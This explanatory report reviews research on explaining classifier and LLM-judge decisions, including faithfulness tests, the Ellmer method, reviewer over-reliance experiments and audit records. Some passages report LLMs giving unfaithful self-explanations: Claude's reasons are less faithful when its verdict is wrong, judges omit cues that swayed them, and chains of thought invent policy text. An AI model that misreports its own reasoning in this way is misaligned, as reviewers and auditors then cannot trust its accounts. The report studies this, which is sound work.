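| Minun | – | 89% |
| CERTA | 0.03 | 100% |

The methods that rerun the model did clearly better than the self-explanations, and the ordering was the same for the other two models. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself. CERTA keeps changing a record until the verdict reverses, so its edits are bound to work, and a test that removes words favours methods that find important words by changing them. But the self-explanations fall short even when judged on their own. About a quarter of Claude's proposed edits left the verdict unchanged, and a reader could not have known which ones without rerunning the model.

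Several blocks of the published figures match to two decimal places across different models. For example, ChatGPT-5 and Llama have the same success rate for field-level edits on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. Claude's word-level figures have no such duplicates, and the gap is large there too.

The self-explanations also depended heavily on the prompt. Claude's rankings of the fields under two different prompts had an average correlation of only 0.31 to 0.37, where 1 means the same order. ChatGPT-5 was more consistent, at 0.61 to 0.66. When the researchers asked for scores by word and then by field, the two rankings were often almost unrelated. The models ran at temperature 0, the setting that makes replies vary least. If an airline reworded its prompt, its judge's explanations could therefore change even if the verdicts stayed similar.

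The most worrying result for a reviewer is that Claude's rankings were much less faithful when its verdict was wrong, by 0.47 to 0.48 on the removal measure with the plain and step-by-step prompts. Solved examples reduced the difference to 0.09, and the other two models showed almost no difference. CERTA's explanations were about equally faithful for right and wrong verdicts. Reviewers need explanations most when the verdict is wrong, so an average over all verdicts could make Claude's self-explanations look much more useful than they are.

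### Using the model's own reasons as a starting point

The better explanations are expensive because they need many model calls. Teofili and colleagues propose a compromise called Ellmer, which uses the self-explanations to decide where to look:

1. Ask the model for its most important features with each of the three prompts.
2. Keep the features that come up most often, starting with five words or half of the fields.
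3. If the model's own scores give these features less than half of the total importance, lengthen the list.
4. Run CERTA, Lemon or Minun, but let it change only the features on the list.

With CERTA in the last step, Ellmer scored 0.05 on the removal test for Claude, nearly as good as CERTA alone, and all of its edits reversed the verdict. The paper reports a token saving of up to tenfold in its summary and of ten- to a hundredfold in its results. Either saving would matter to an organisation that explains thousands of decisions.

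Ellmer treats the model's reasons as guesses to test, which seems right. But if the chief inspector's remark sways the judge and the judge never lists it as important, Ellmer will never change the remark and so will miss its influence. The safeguard in step 3 doesn't help, because it relies on the judge's own scores, and a judge that confidently assigns all the importance to "pump" and "injury" will pass. This risk may be acceptable for a routine check of a verdict, but an auditor looking for hidden influences should run the full method or test the suspected cue directly.

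### Why film reviews gave a different answer

Brandl and Eberle (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about self-explanations in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*. They asked four open models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to find signs of forced labour in news articles. After a correct answer, the model had to copy out the words that supported it. People had already marked the supporting words in the same texts.

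For comparison, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the score of the model's answer back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed. The method needs access to the model's weights but doesn't need repeated queries.

The models' choices resembled the human ones far more than LRP's did. On English film reviews, three of the four models scored 0.53 to 0.60 for agreement with people on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. LRP scored near zero in most comparisons. The models agreed with people much less on vague categories, scoring only 0.06 to 0.16 on "abuse of vulnerability", one of the forced labour indicators.

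Brandl and Eberle measured faithfulness by masking the chosen words and recording how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The words chosen by the models, by LRP and by humans all did about equally well. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification.

At first sight this contradicts the entity-resolution study, but several differences between the two could account for it.

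The self-explanations were compared with LRP, which gave the most relevance to words in the instructions, such as the category definition or the question itself. Removing the words LRP chose had little effect on the answer, so matching it on this test is much easier than matching CERTA, which finds words by seeing what changes the verdict. LRP may still describe the computation accurately, since a model has to use the question to answer it, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which words in the review mattered.

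The tasks also differ in how easily one can guess the cause of a decision. In a film review, a word like "hilarious" is the obvious reason for a positive label and very probably the actual cause, so a sensible guess based on the text will usually be right about the model. When a model compares two camera records, the importance of "D850" in one depends on what the other contains, so a guess is more likely to be wrong.

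Brandl and Eberle asked for explanations only when the model was right. If other models behave like Claude in the entity-resolution study, their study leaves out the cases where self-explanations are worst.

On the film reviews, people who had never seen the models highlighted words that affected the models' answers about as much as the words the models chose themselves. A model's self-explanation could therefore score well without any insight into its own workings, because the model has learned what people find important in a review. This hardly matters to a reviewer, since a sensible highlight still leads to the relevant words. An auditor has more reason for concern, because good results on easy cases are weak evidence that the model can report an unusual reason.

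Brandl and Eberle also had to limit the number of words the models could give as their reason. Without a limit, the models returned about 80% of the review, while people had marked about 30%.

### Which system makes better decisions?

An explanation of a bad decision can help someone find the mistake, but an organisation would usually prefer fewer mistakes. The choice between a small classifier and an LLM judge therefore depends partly on how accurate each is, which depends on how many labelled examples are available.

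Small models do very well when they have plenty of labelled training data. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned text encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, each with between 25,000 and 560,000 training texts. The encoders were competitive and often more accurate, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and response time. The benchmark tasks, such as classifying film reviews and news topics, have clear labels, so they suit trained classifiers particularly well.

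Content moderation is a harder test because the policies are longer and the categories overlap. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a policy supplied by the user and decide whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger model an accuracy of 46.3% on an internal test with several policies at once:

| Model | Correct on every policy |
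|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

The figure understates the model's accuracy on individual policies, because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. For example, with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get all ten right on only 46% of texts. The report doesn't state the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy on a single one. On two public test sets with simpler scoring, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%.

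OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform these models when the models reason directly from a policy. It gives no figures, but a company has little reason to understate its own product. It also says that such models are too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes, and that it uses smaller classifiers internally to choose which content its Safety Reasoner should examine. The models' chains of thought can also contain invented content, including policy language that doesn't match the policy supplied, so a reviewer who reads that a text "breaks rule 4" should check rule 4 in that policy.

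Trained classifiers are weak on text unlike their training data. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters and five labels: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Early versions had an average F1 of about 0.90 on texts like those in training. On 520 adversarial prompts, written mostly as commands to a chatbot, the average F1 was about 0.60, even with thresholds chosen on the test set. The classifier still ranked the prompts well, but it scored the harmful ones far too low.

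The same study shows that an accuracy figure can easily mislead. About 97% of the adversarial prompts carry the crime label, so a program that labeled every prompt "crime" and nothing else would get an F1 of 0.910 when all the labels are pooled. The set also contains almost no harmless text, and with thresholds fitted to it, the classifier flagged every harmless input as crime. Górski and colleagues report a second set of thresholds, fitted to a better mix of inputs, that catch fewer of the adversarial prompts but are usable.

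### Two opinions that share their mistakes

An airline might have a classifier score every report and an LLM judge give a reasoned second opinion on the doubtful ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how much such a combination could gain.

One study compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three fast, cheap LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models were Jev, from a company called TypeSafe, and Perplexity's Decider. Although the Decider is a modified language model with 27 billion parameters, it gives a reviewer a score without a reason, as a small classifier does. All five models assessed essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers against the same written criteria, and the researchers compared the 5,003 verdicts with human ones.

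Each decision model was compared with the LLM judges 27 times. Jev was significantly more accurate in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. The other differences were not significant. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. No system was consistently good. On one set of assistant replies, always giving the same rating would have been right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three LLM judges.

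The systems also tended to make the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong with high confidence, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Sending the least certain cases to an LLM judge therefore added little accuracy, at most 2.7 points over the best single system, even with the best possible thresholds chosen after the fact.

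Some of these shared mistakes may be differences of convention. On most of the graded scales, Jev and the LLM judges all gave lower marks than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch think this could happen if the human raters followed unwritten rules. Either way, a reviewer shouldn't count a score and a written reason that agree as two independent pieces of evidence. If a classifier gives the hydraulic report a high injury score and an LLM judge writes a persuasive paragraph about the injury, both may have misread the same phrase.

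### Letting a language model read and a regression decide

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, built the combination described earlier for a platform's messages, in which a language model fills in a form and a readable model decides. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the form, a short list of yes-or-no questions, and fills it in. A logistic regression then uses the answers to make the decision.

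The system starts with ten questions, answers them for every training text and fits the regression. It then gives the language model the texts that the regression misclassified, how often the answer to each question is yes in each category, and how much accuracy falls if a question is dropped. The language model keeps the useful questions and replaces the others. After 15 rounds, the system keeps the best list. For news topics, one question was whether the text contains sports terms, such as the names of athletes and leagues.

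The researchers used 500 examples per task and compared the result with a logistic regression on single words and with the same language model deciding by itself:

| Task | Word weights | Ten first-draft questions | Ten revised questions | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4) | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions (7) | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

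The language model easily beat the regressions on news topics, since categories like "sports" need no explanation. The encoders that did well on the same news data had learned from 120,000 examples, while the regressions here learned from 400. An LLM judge is probably the better choice when labels are scarce and the categories are obvious.

The result was the opposite for credit risk. The language model classified 77% to 85% of all applicants as risky, including 74% to 86% of the safe ones. A lender that relied on it would have wrongly rejected those safe applicants, and the model could have written a fluent reason for each refusal. The ten questions, which included simple numerical tests such as whether the applicant had at least one account insolvent for over 60 days, gave balanced results.

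The differences are uncertain because each test set had only 100 cases and the researchers repeated the test only three times. The credit data consists of numbers, which the researchers converted to text, but they left out the obvious alternative, a boosted-tree model trained on the numbers themselves. A lender doesn't need a language model for a task like that.

The method makes more sense for something like the maintenance reports. Suppose the question "Was anyone hurt?" has a weight of +4 and the other answers add up to −2. The injury score is then 0.88 if the answer is yes and 0.12 if it is no. The reviewer can see that this answer decided the outcome and can check it against the words "no injury". An ordinary rationale might also mention the phrase, but it wouldn't show how much the phrase counted.

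One wrong answer can also do a lot of damage. If the language model misreads "no injury", the regression will add 4 to the sum, and Butler and colleagues point out that such errors pass into the classifier. The chief inspector's remark could still influence the answer to "Was anyone hurt?" without leaving a trace. However, the auditor can run the hint test on each question separately, which is easier than running it on a free-form judgement because every question has a definite answer that people can check.

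Building the list took about 5,000 calls to the language model per task. After that, the system needs one call per text, the same as an LLM judge, so it costs more to run than a small classifier.

### The approaches side by side

Organisations also have to consider how often their rules change. If the airline decides that bruises no longer count as injuries, it can edit the LLM judge's rubric the same day, though it should test the new wording before relying on it. A trained classifier would need new labels and retraining. With the hybrid, the airline can reword the question about injuries, but it must then answer it again for the training reports and refit the weights.

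Valdes Gonzalez notes that an organisation can reproduce an old decision exactly by storing a fine-tuned encoder's weights and settings, while the provider of a rented model may change the model without the customer's involvement.

In this table, "attributions" means SHAP or a similar method applied to a model that people can't read directly, whether an encoder, boosted trees or an LLM judge.

| | Word-based logistic regression | Unreadable model with attributions | LLM judge with a written reason | LLM answers with logistic regression |
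|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Shows the whole calculation | Accounts for the total change in score but can hide interactions | Can leave out anything | Shows the final calculation, but not how the LLM reached its answers |
| Faithfulness | Exact | Depends on the method and baseline | Varies by model, prompt and type of influence | Exact for the weights, uncertain for the answers |
| Repeatability | Same result until someone retrains it | Can vary with sampling and retraining | Can vary with the prompt and with model updates | Weights stay fixed, but the answers can vary |
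| Cost of an explanation | Almost nothing | Often hundreds or thousands of model runs, cheap for an encoder and expensive for an LLM | A few more words of output | No extra calls beyond the one that answers the questions |
| Change of policy | New labels and retraining | The same for a trained model; a new prompt for an LLM judge | A new prompt and a new test | New questions, new answers and refitted weights |
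| Readability | Easy for one decision, hard for thousands of weights | Needs some training to interpret | Easy for anyone | Easy, with about ten questions and their weights |

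## Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

Even a complete and faithful explanation is of little use if it doesn't change the reviewer's decisions. The reviewer's job is to accept the software's correct decisions and overturn its wrong ones. An explanation may help with the first task but hinder the second, so an experiment has to measure them separately.

### How accuracy can rise while reviewers catch fewer mistakes

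Suppose a reviewer at the airline checks 1,000 labels, of which the classifier got 900 right and 100 wrong. These figures are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 810 of 900 (90%) | 864 of 900 (96%) |
| Wrong labels overturned | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Correct final decisions | 870 (87.0%) | 904 (90.4%) |

Explanations raise the reviewer's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points but reduce the number of mistakes the reviewer catches by a third. The classifier alone was right 900 times, so a reviewer with explanations gives the airline only four more correct decisions than having no reviewer.

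If the classifier is right with probability p, and the reviewer accepts a fraction a of its correct labels and overturns a fraction r of its wrong ones, the final accuracy is p × a + (1 − p) × r. When p is 0.9, a one-point gain in a offsets a nine-point drop in r. As the classifier improves, its mistakes count for less in the final accuracy, and a reviewer who agrees with everything scores higher.

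Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If letting a wrong label through costs the airline four times as much as overturning a correct one, the total cost is 90 + 4 × 40 = 250 without explanations and 36 + 4 × 60 = 276 with them. In that case, explanations make the result worse even though they raise accuracy.

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Some experiments can't detect it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases where the advice was correct, which the paper lists as a limitation. Anything that made participants follow the advice more often would therefore have improved their accuracy.

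### Highlights against a plain confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight early experiments with explanations and found that in every case the model alone did better than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. Explanations had seemed to help in these experiments because they moved people closer to the model's accuracy.

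Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Each worker judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

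Some participants worked alone. The others saw the model's recommendation with a confidence score, which the researchers had calibrated for the reviews. Most of these participants also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either words chosen by LIME or phrases that one of the researchers had picked. For the LSAT, it was a short argument based on a test-preparation book, because the researchers found no software that could write a reasonable one.

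On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, people with the confidence score 89%, and people with the score and highlights for the predicted label 88%. On all three tasks, people with the model outperformed either alone. But no kind of explanation, including those written by people, did significantly better than the confidence score by itself.

The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, participants who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes on the book reviews, and that they may have learned from a few obvious ones to discount its advice.

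Unfaithful highlights probably don't explain these results. A pilot study with 50 workers per condition used a logistic regression model and took the highlights from its own word weights. Average accuracy didn't improve there either, and highlighting the words for the predicted label again made people slightly better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong.

The researchers also tried highlighting words for both labels, but only when the model's confidence was below its median. Participants then agreed less with the low-confidence recommendations, as intended, but their overall accuracy was no higher. The mix of correct and incorrect recommendations may explain this. In each set of reviews, seven of the model's eight mistakes fell in the less confident half, so participants could already use the confidence score to decide where to look. But 18 of the 25 recommendations in that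 half were correct, so a participant who became more suspicious of all of them would have rejected many correct ones.

Participants did like the best explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who were shown the researcher's phrases in this adaptive way found the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. An airline that surveyed its reviewers about such a display could easily conclude that it was working, even if it didn't help them catch more mistakes.

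### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

Crowd workers may not know enough to recognise a bad explanation, but clinicians should. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

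The clinicians assessed two patients without help, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap laid over the X-ray to show which areas had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and not the relevant parts of the lungs.

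| Help | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmap recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but heatmaps are very unlikely to undo most of the harm. With the standard model, the heatmap added 1.5 points, but the intervals with and without it overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that it helped.

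This failure is striking because the explanation exposed the fault. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from the bones is using the wrong evidence, and these clinicians knew where pneumonia shows on an X-ray. But to recognise the fault, they also had to understand that the colours described the model's reasoning and that this reasoning could be bad. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a news article for radiologists, reports that about two thirds of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased for or against particular groups of patients.

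*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three rounds. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

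### Written reasons from a language model

The explanations in those experiments were highlights, heatmaps or short texts written by people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written by language models and got very different results on two kinds of problem.

In one task, 80 science and engineering students each answered ten hard LSAT questions while seeing ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. Twenty students saw only the answers. The others also saw ChatGPT-5's reasons, the written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study, or a probability for each option. In the other task, 100 students solved RAVEN visual puzzles, which involve working out which shape completes a grid. They worked alone or with one of four kinds of help, again with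 six correct answers out of ten.

Cohen and colleagues counted a wrong answer as corrected only if the student rejected it and also found the right one:

| Task and help | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, with expert reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
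| LSAT, with LLM reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| RAVEN, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| RAVEN, with LLM reasons | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |

On the LSAT, the language model's reasons improved both rates, and only the students who saw these reasons beat the 60% that ChatGPT-5 would have scored alone. This is the clearest success for explanations in any of these experiments, but the students still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

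On the visual puzzles, students given written reasons accepted most of the correct answers but corrected only about one in six of the wrong ones. The four kinds of help did not differ significantly in either rate or in overall accuracy. Accuracy was far higher with any of them than the 24.6% for students working alone, and nearly all of that improvement came from being given the answer itself.

In a smaller experiment with 27 students, explanations made the students more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy on the puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

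The two tasks differ in more than subject. The puzzle experiments used older models, and a verbal description of a visual pattern is awkward to apply. LSAT questions and the reasons for their answers are both text, so students can compare them directly. Cohen and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate these causes.

Differences between the prompts may also help explain the results. ChatGPT-5 was told to write a sentence or two about each answer choice and how it related to the argument, and the students received the text unedited. If they saw comments on every option, they were reading something much closer to a comparison than to a defence of one answer. For the puzzles, the prompt requested an explanation of the best choice only. A student who doubts the recommended answer needs some reason to prefer another, and only text that discusses the other options provides one.

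The LSAT result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. With 20 students and four wrong answers each, the figures of 47.5% and 27.5% amount to 38 and 22 corrections out of 80. The published test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrections are identical, which looks like a copying error. It is therefore uncertain whether the difference in corrections was significant. The study also had no group that answered the questions without help.

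### Evidence for and against each option

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether showing alternatives helps. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content and give reasons. The experiment used an imitation social media feed with ten harmless posts and two that broke German criminal law, for example through hate speech or drug sales. The 450 participants, ordinary internet users in Germany, had to report the illegal posts under the correct legal provision.

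A third of the participants had no assistance. Another third had a conventional assistant that marked one provision and gave a short reason for it. The rest had what the researchers call evaluative AI, which listed arguments for and against the candidate provisions without marking any. For each assisted participant, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When the evaluative assistant was wrong, its stronger arguments favored the same incorrect provision that the conventional assistant marked.

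| | Conventional assistant | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gain when the AI was wrong is large. It was greatest where the wrong provision closely resembled the right one, and smaller where the suggestion was irrelevant, which more users noticed anyway. The 4.7-point loss when the AI was right was not statistically significant, but the study could not establish that the two assistants were equally good in those cases.

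If both figures are taken at face value, users of the conventional assistant are more accurate on average only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would choose correctly in 84.7% of cases, compared with 81.6% for users shown arguments for and against. But they would also go wrong on 54% of the AI's mistakes instead of 26%, so a platform that chose by average accuracy alone would pick the display that lets twice as many mistakes through.

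The evaluative assistant in this experiment both added counterarguments and withheld a recommendation, so users may have done better simply because nothing was already marked. The accuracy tests compare only the two assistants and don't show whether either is better than no help. Because Sekwenz and colleagues excluded people who reported harmless posts, the results also don't show whether assistance leads to false reports.

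The arguments didn't improve the reasons users wrote for reporting. Two trained raters scored these reasons and found no reliable difference between the three groups. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, users shown arguments for and against asked for severe action such as removal 91.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for users of the conventional assistant. The difference was not significant, but there was no sign that choosing the right provision led users to ask for milder action.

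### When can an explanation add anything?

These results look contradictory. Highlights didn't help with beer reviews, written reasons helped with the LSAT, and heatmaps that exposed a broken model barely helped doctors. Guo and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational reviewer gains nothing from an explanation, but they also offer a way to work out how much a real reviewer could gain.

The method compares several levels of performance on the same task. For example, 40% of the maintenance reports that the classifier scored around 0.60 for injury describe a real injury. Someone who knew only that share would do best to reject every flag, and would be right 60% of the time. Suppose that a perfect reader of the reports would be right 98% of the time, and the airline's reviewers, without explanations, 92%. The perfect reader then gains 38 percentage points from reading the reports, and explanations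 could add at most six points to the reviewers' accuracy. If the reviewers reach 94% in an experiment with explanations, the explanations have added two of those six points.

An explanation can capture some of that remainder in two ways. It may indicate the right answer, as when highlighted words are good evidence for a label. Or it may help the reviewer use something already in the case, as when a highlight on "injury" draws attention to the "no" in front of it. On this account, an explanation must provide or bring out information about the right answer that the reviewer isn't already using, in a form the reviewer can use.

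Guo and colleagues reanalysed the beer and book review data from Bansal's experiment and found that most of the explanations held almost no information about the right label beyond what people's own decisions already contained. Readers can usually tell from a beer review whether the writer liked the beer. The explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.01. The researchers could have predicted this small effect by first testing people without explanations.

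In a reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlights from LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlights on random words raised it by 7. Random highlights can't indicate the right answer and seem unlikely to help anyone read the review. More likely, any highlighting made the model look more competent, so people followed it more often. That would raise accuracy because models for this task are right about 87% of the time, while people alone barely beat guessing. If so, up to 7 of the 10 points came from people following the model more often, which would have lowered their accuracy with a worse model.

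The heatmaps gave the doctors information they lacked and needed, that the model was basing its diagnoses on patients' age, but few doctors seem to have been able to use it. Guo and colleagues remark that a general summary of a model's accuracy can be more useful than an explanation of one case if people can learn from it when to trust their own knowledge. A warning that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80 might have helped more than the heatmaps, though the experiment didn't test this.

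The students and the social media users had more to gain from explanations. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, but its logic is hard to follow, and a clear sentence about each option spares the student some of the reasoning. Few ordinary users know which section of the German criminal code covers incitement, so arguments about the alternatives give them something to reason with.

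It is easy to explain results this way after the fact. If an explanation helps, it must have given the reviewer something they lacked and could use, and if it doesn't, the reviewer must have known it already or been unable to use it. The account makes a firm prediction only where it sets a low ceiling on improvement, as with the beer reviews. Where the ceiling is high, it takes an experiment to find out how much of the possible improvement a particular display will produce.

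The reanalyses also measure value by accuracy, so they have the same problem with averages. The method allows other scoring rules, so the airline could count a missed mistake as four times as bad as a needless correction and calculate the ceiling with those weights. An explanation that mainly encourages agreement would then score much worse.

### Scores, highlights and written reasons

Other explanations should be judged by whether they help reviewers more than a calibrated score does, and in most of these experiments they didn't. A calibrated score is short, takes almost no effort to produce, and shows a reviewer which decisions to check carefully. A score that is high for right and wrong answers alike doesn't show which ones to check. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong LSAT answers, and students who saw its probabilities did no better than students who saw only the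 answer.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if software had used the probabilities to choose between the model's answer and the student's. The software would accept the model's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keep the student's. This would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% when the same students made every decision themselves. The calculation reuses the students' answers, so it isn't an independent test, but it suggests that they found the probabilities clear but didn't make full use of them.

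Highlighted words have an advantage over a separate paragraph of explanation because they keep the reviewer looking at the text. But in the experiments, highlights for the predicted label mostly made people agree with the model more, and in short texts they added little that people couldn't see for themselves. People spent about 17 seconds on each beer review. Highlights may help more in a ten-page incident report, where a reviewer could easily miss the one relevant sentence, but none of these experiments used texts that long.

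Written reasons have the strongest effects, and can either help people follow a difficult argument or persuade them of a wrong answer. People did best with text that discussed several options, and did poorly on the puzzles and in the reporting task with text that argued for a single answer. For the airline, this favours an LLM judge that gives the evidence for and against the injury label over one that gives a verdict and justifies it.

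A meta-analysis cited by Guo and colleagues covered 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, about half of which included explanations, and found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. The two favourable results from 2026 are too few to overturn that finding, though they involve a kind of explanation that most of the earlier studies could not have included.

### What about trained reviewers?

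The experiments on text tested crowd workers, students and ordinary internet users. The experiments with professionals tested clinicians, who mostly saw heatmaps or lists of influential features. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, for instance, intensive care doctors chose drug doses with patient data alone, with information from other clinicians, with an AI suggestion, or with a suggestion and the importance of each feature. None of these studies compared how many mistakes trained content moderators or aviation safety analysts caught when they saw the same decisions with a score, with highlighted words and with a written reason.

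Professional training may not protect people from over-reliance. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts rated the quality of a system's advice lower than non-experts did, but made about as many errors when the advice was wrong. Unlike most of the participants in these studies, moderators know the policy, which by Guo and colleagues' account leaves less for an explanation to add.

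Platforms have reasons to use written explanations without waiting for such a study. In a survey of the field, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe language models that summarise evidence for human moderators and draft explanations based on the policy. They say this makes enforcement more consistent. It may well do so, but enforcement would also be consistent if moderators all accepted the same wrong draft.

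Working conditions also differ from those in the experiments. The model was wrong in 16% to 50% of the assisted cases in the main experiments, and Bansal's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A moderator may see hundreds of correct decisions for each wrong one and never hear about the errors they missed. Moderators probably pay less attention under those conditions, and according to an editorial published with the study of hospital clinicians, time pressure is likely to make over-reliance worse. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes in a real queue than students or crowd workers do in experiments.

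## What should the record of a decision contain?

If reviewers miss a mistake, someone may have to find it later using only what the airline kept. The mechanic might appeal months after the flag, or an auditor might want to know how the system treated a whole year of reports. An audit record is the stored material that lets someone reconstruct and check a decision. Ideally, a stranger could repeat the computation from the record and get the same result.

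### The classifier's record

For the word-based logistic regression, the record of the hydraulic report could look like this (all entries are invented):

| Item | Stored entry |
|---|---|
| Input | "Hydraulic pump replaced, no injury", with the report number and time |
| Feature values | "hydraulic", "pump", "replaced", "no" and "injury" each 1, all other words 0 |
| Model | Version 14: the file of weights and the code that splits text into words |
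| Scores | Equipment fault 0.75, procedural error 0.10, injury 0.60 |
| Thresholds | 0.50 for every label |
| Labels applied | Equipment fault, injury |
| Calibration | Of 60 test reports with injury scores from 0.5 to 0.7, 24 described a real injury |
| Reviewer's screen | The report, the scores, and "injury" highlighted |
| Reviewer's decision | Removed the injury label, 21 seconds after opening the report |
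| Reviewer's reason | "Technician wrote 'no injury'. The highlighted word belongs to that phrase." |

Anyone can use the weights and the feature values to redo the sum of 0.4 and the score of 0.60 by hand. The record should hold the feature values as well as the text because the software that turns text into features can change. Many text-processing programs can drop common words such as "no" before counting. If an update switched this on, the same report and the same weights would give a sum of 0.8 and a score of 0.69. An auditor with both the text and the feature values could see where the difference came from.

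Thresholds change too. If the airline lowers the injury threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 in June, the same model will not flag a report scored 0.40 in May but will flag an identical one in July. The calibration entry records what a score meant at the time. Without it, a later reader would probably take a score of 0.60 to mean a 60% chance of an injury, when 40% of reports with that score actually involved one.

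An auditor who suspects that a clerk's careless labels caused the model's mistake needs to find the training data. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's logging rules, recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and a run ID that lets a team reconstruct the whole process that produced a model. If the airline uses an encoder with SHAP values instead, it should also record the baseline, the unit of text and the number of sampled orderings, because the attributions depend on all three.

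### The judge's record

The LLM judge needs a longer record, since nobody can recompute its verdict from a list of weights:

| Item | Stored entry |
|---|---|
| Input | "Hydraulic pump replaced, no injury", with the report number and time |
| Model | The provider's name and the exact dated version |
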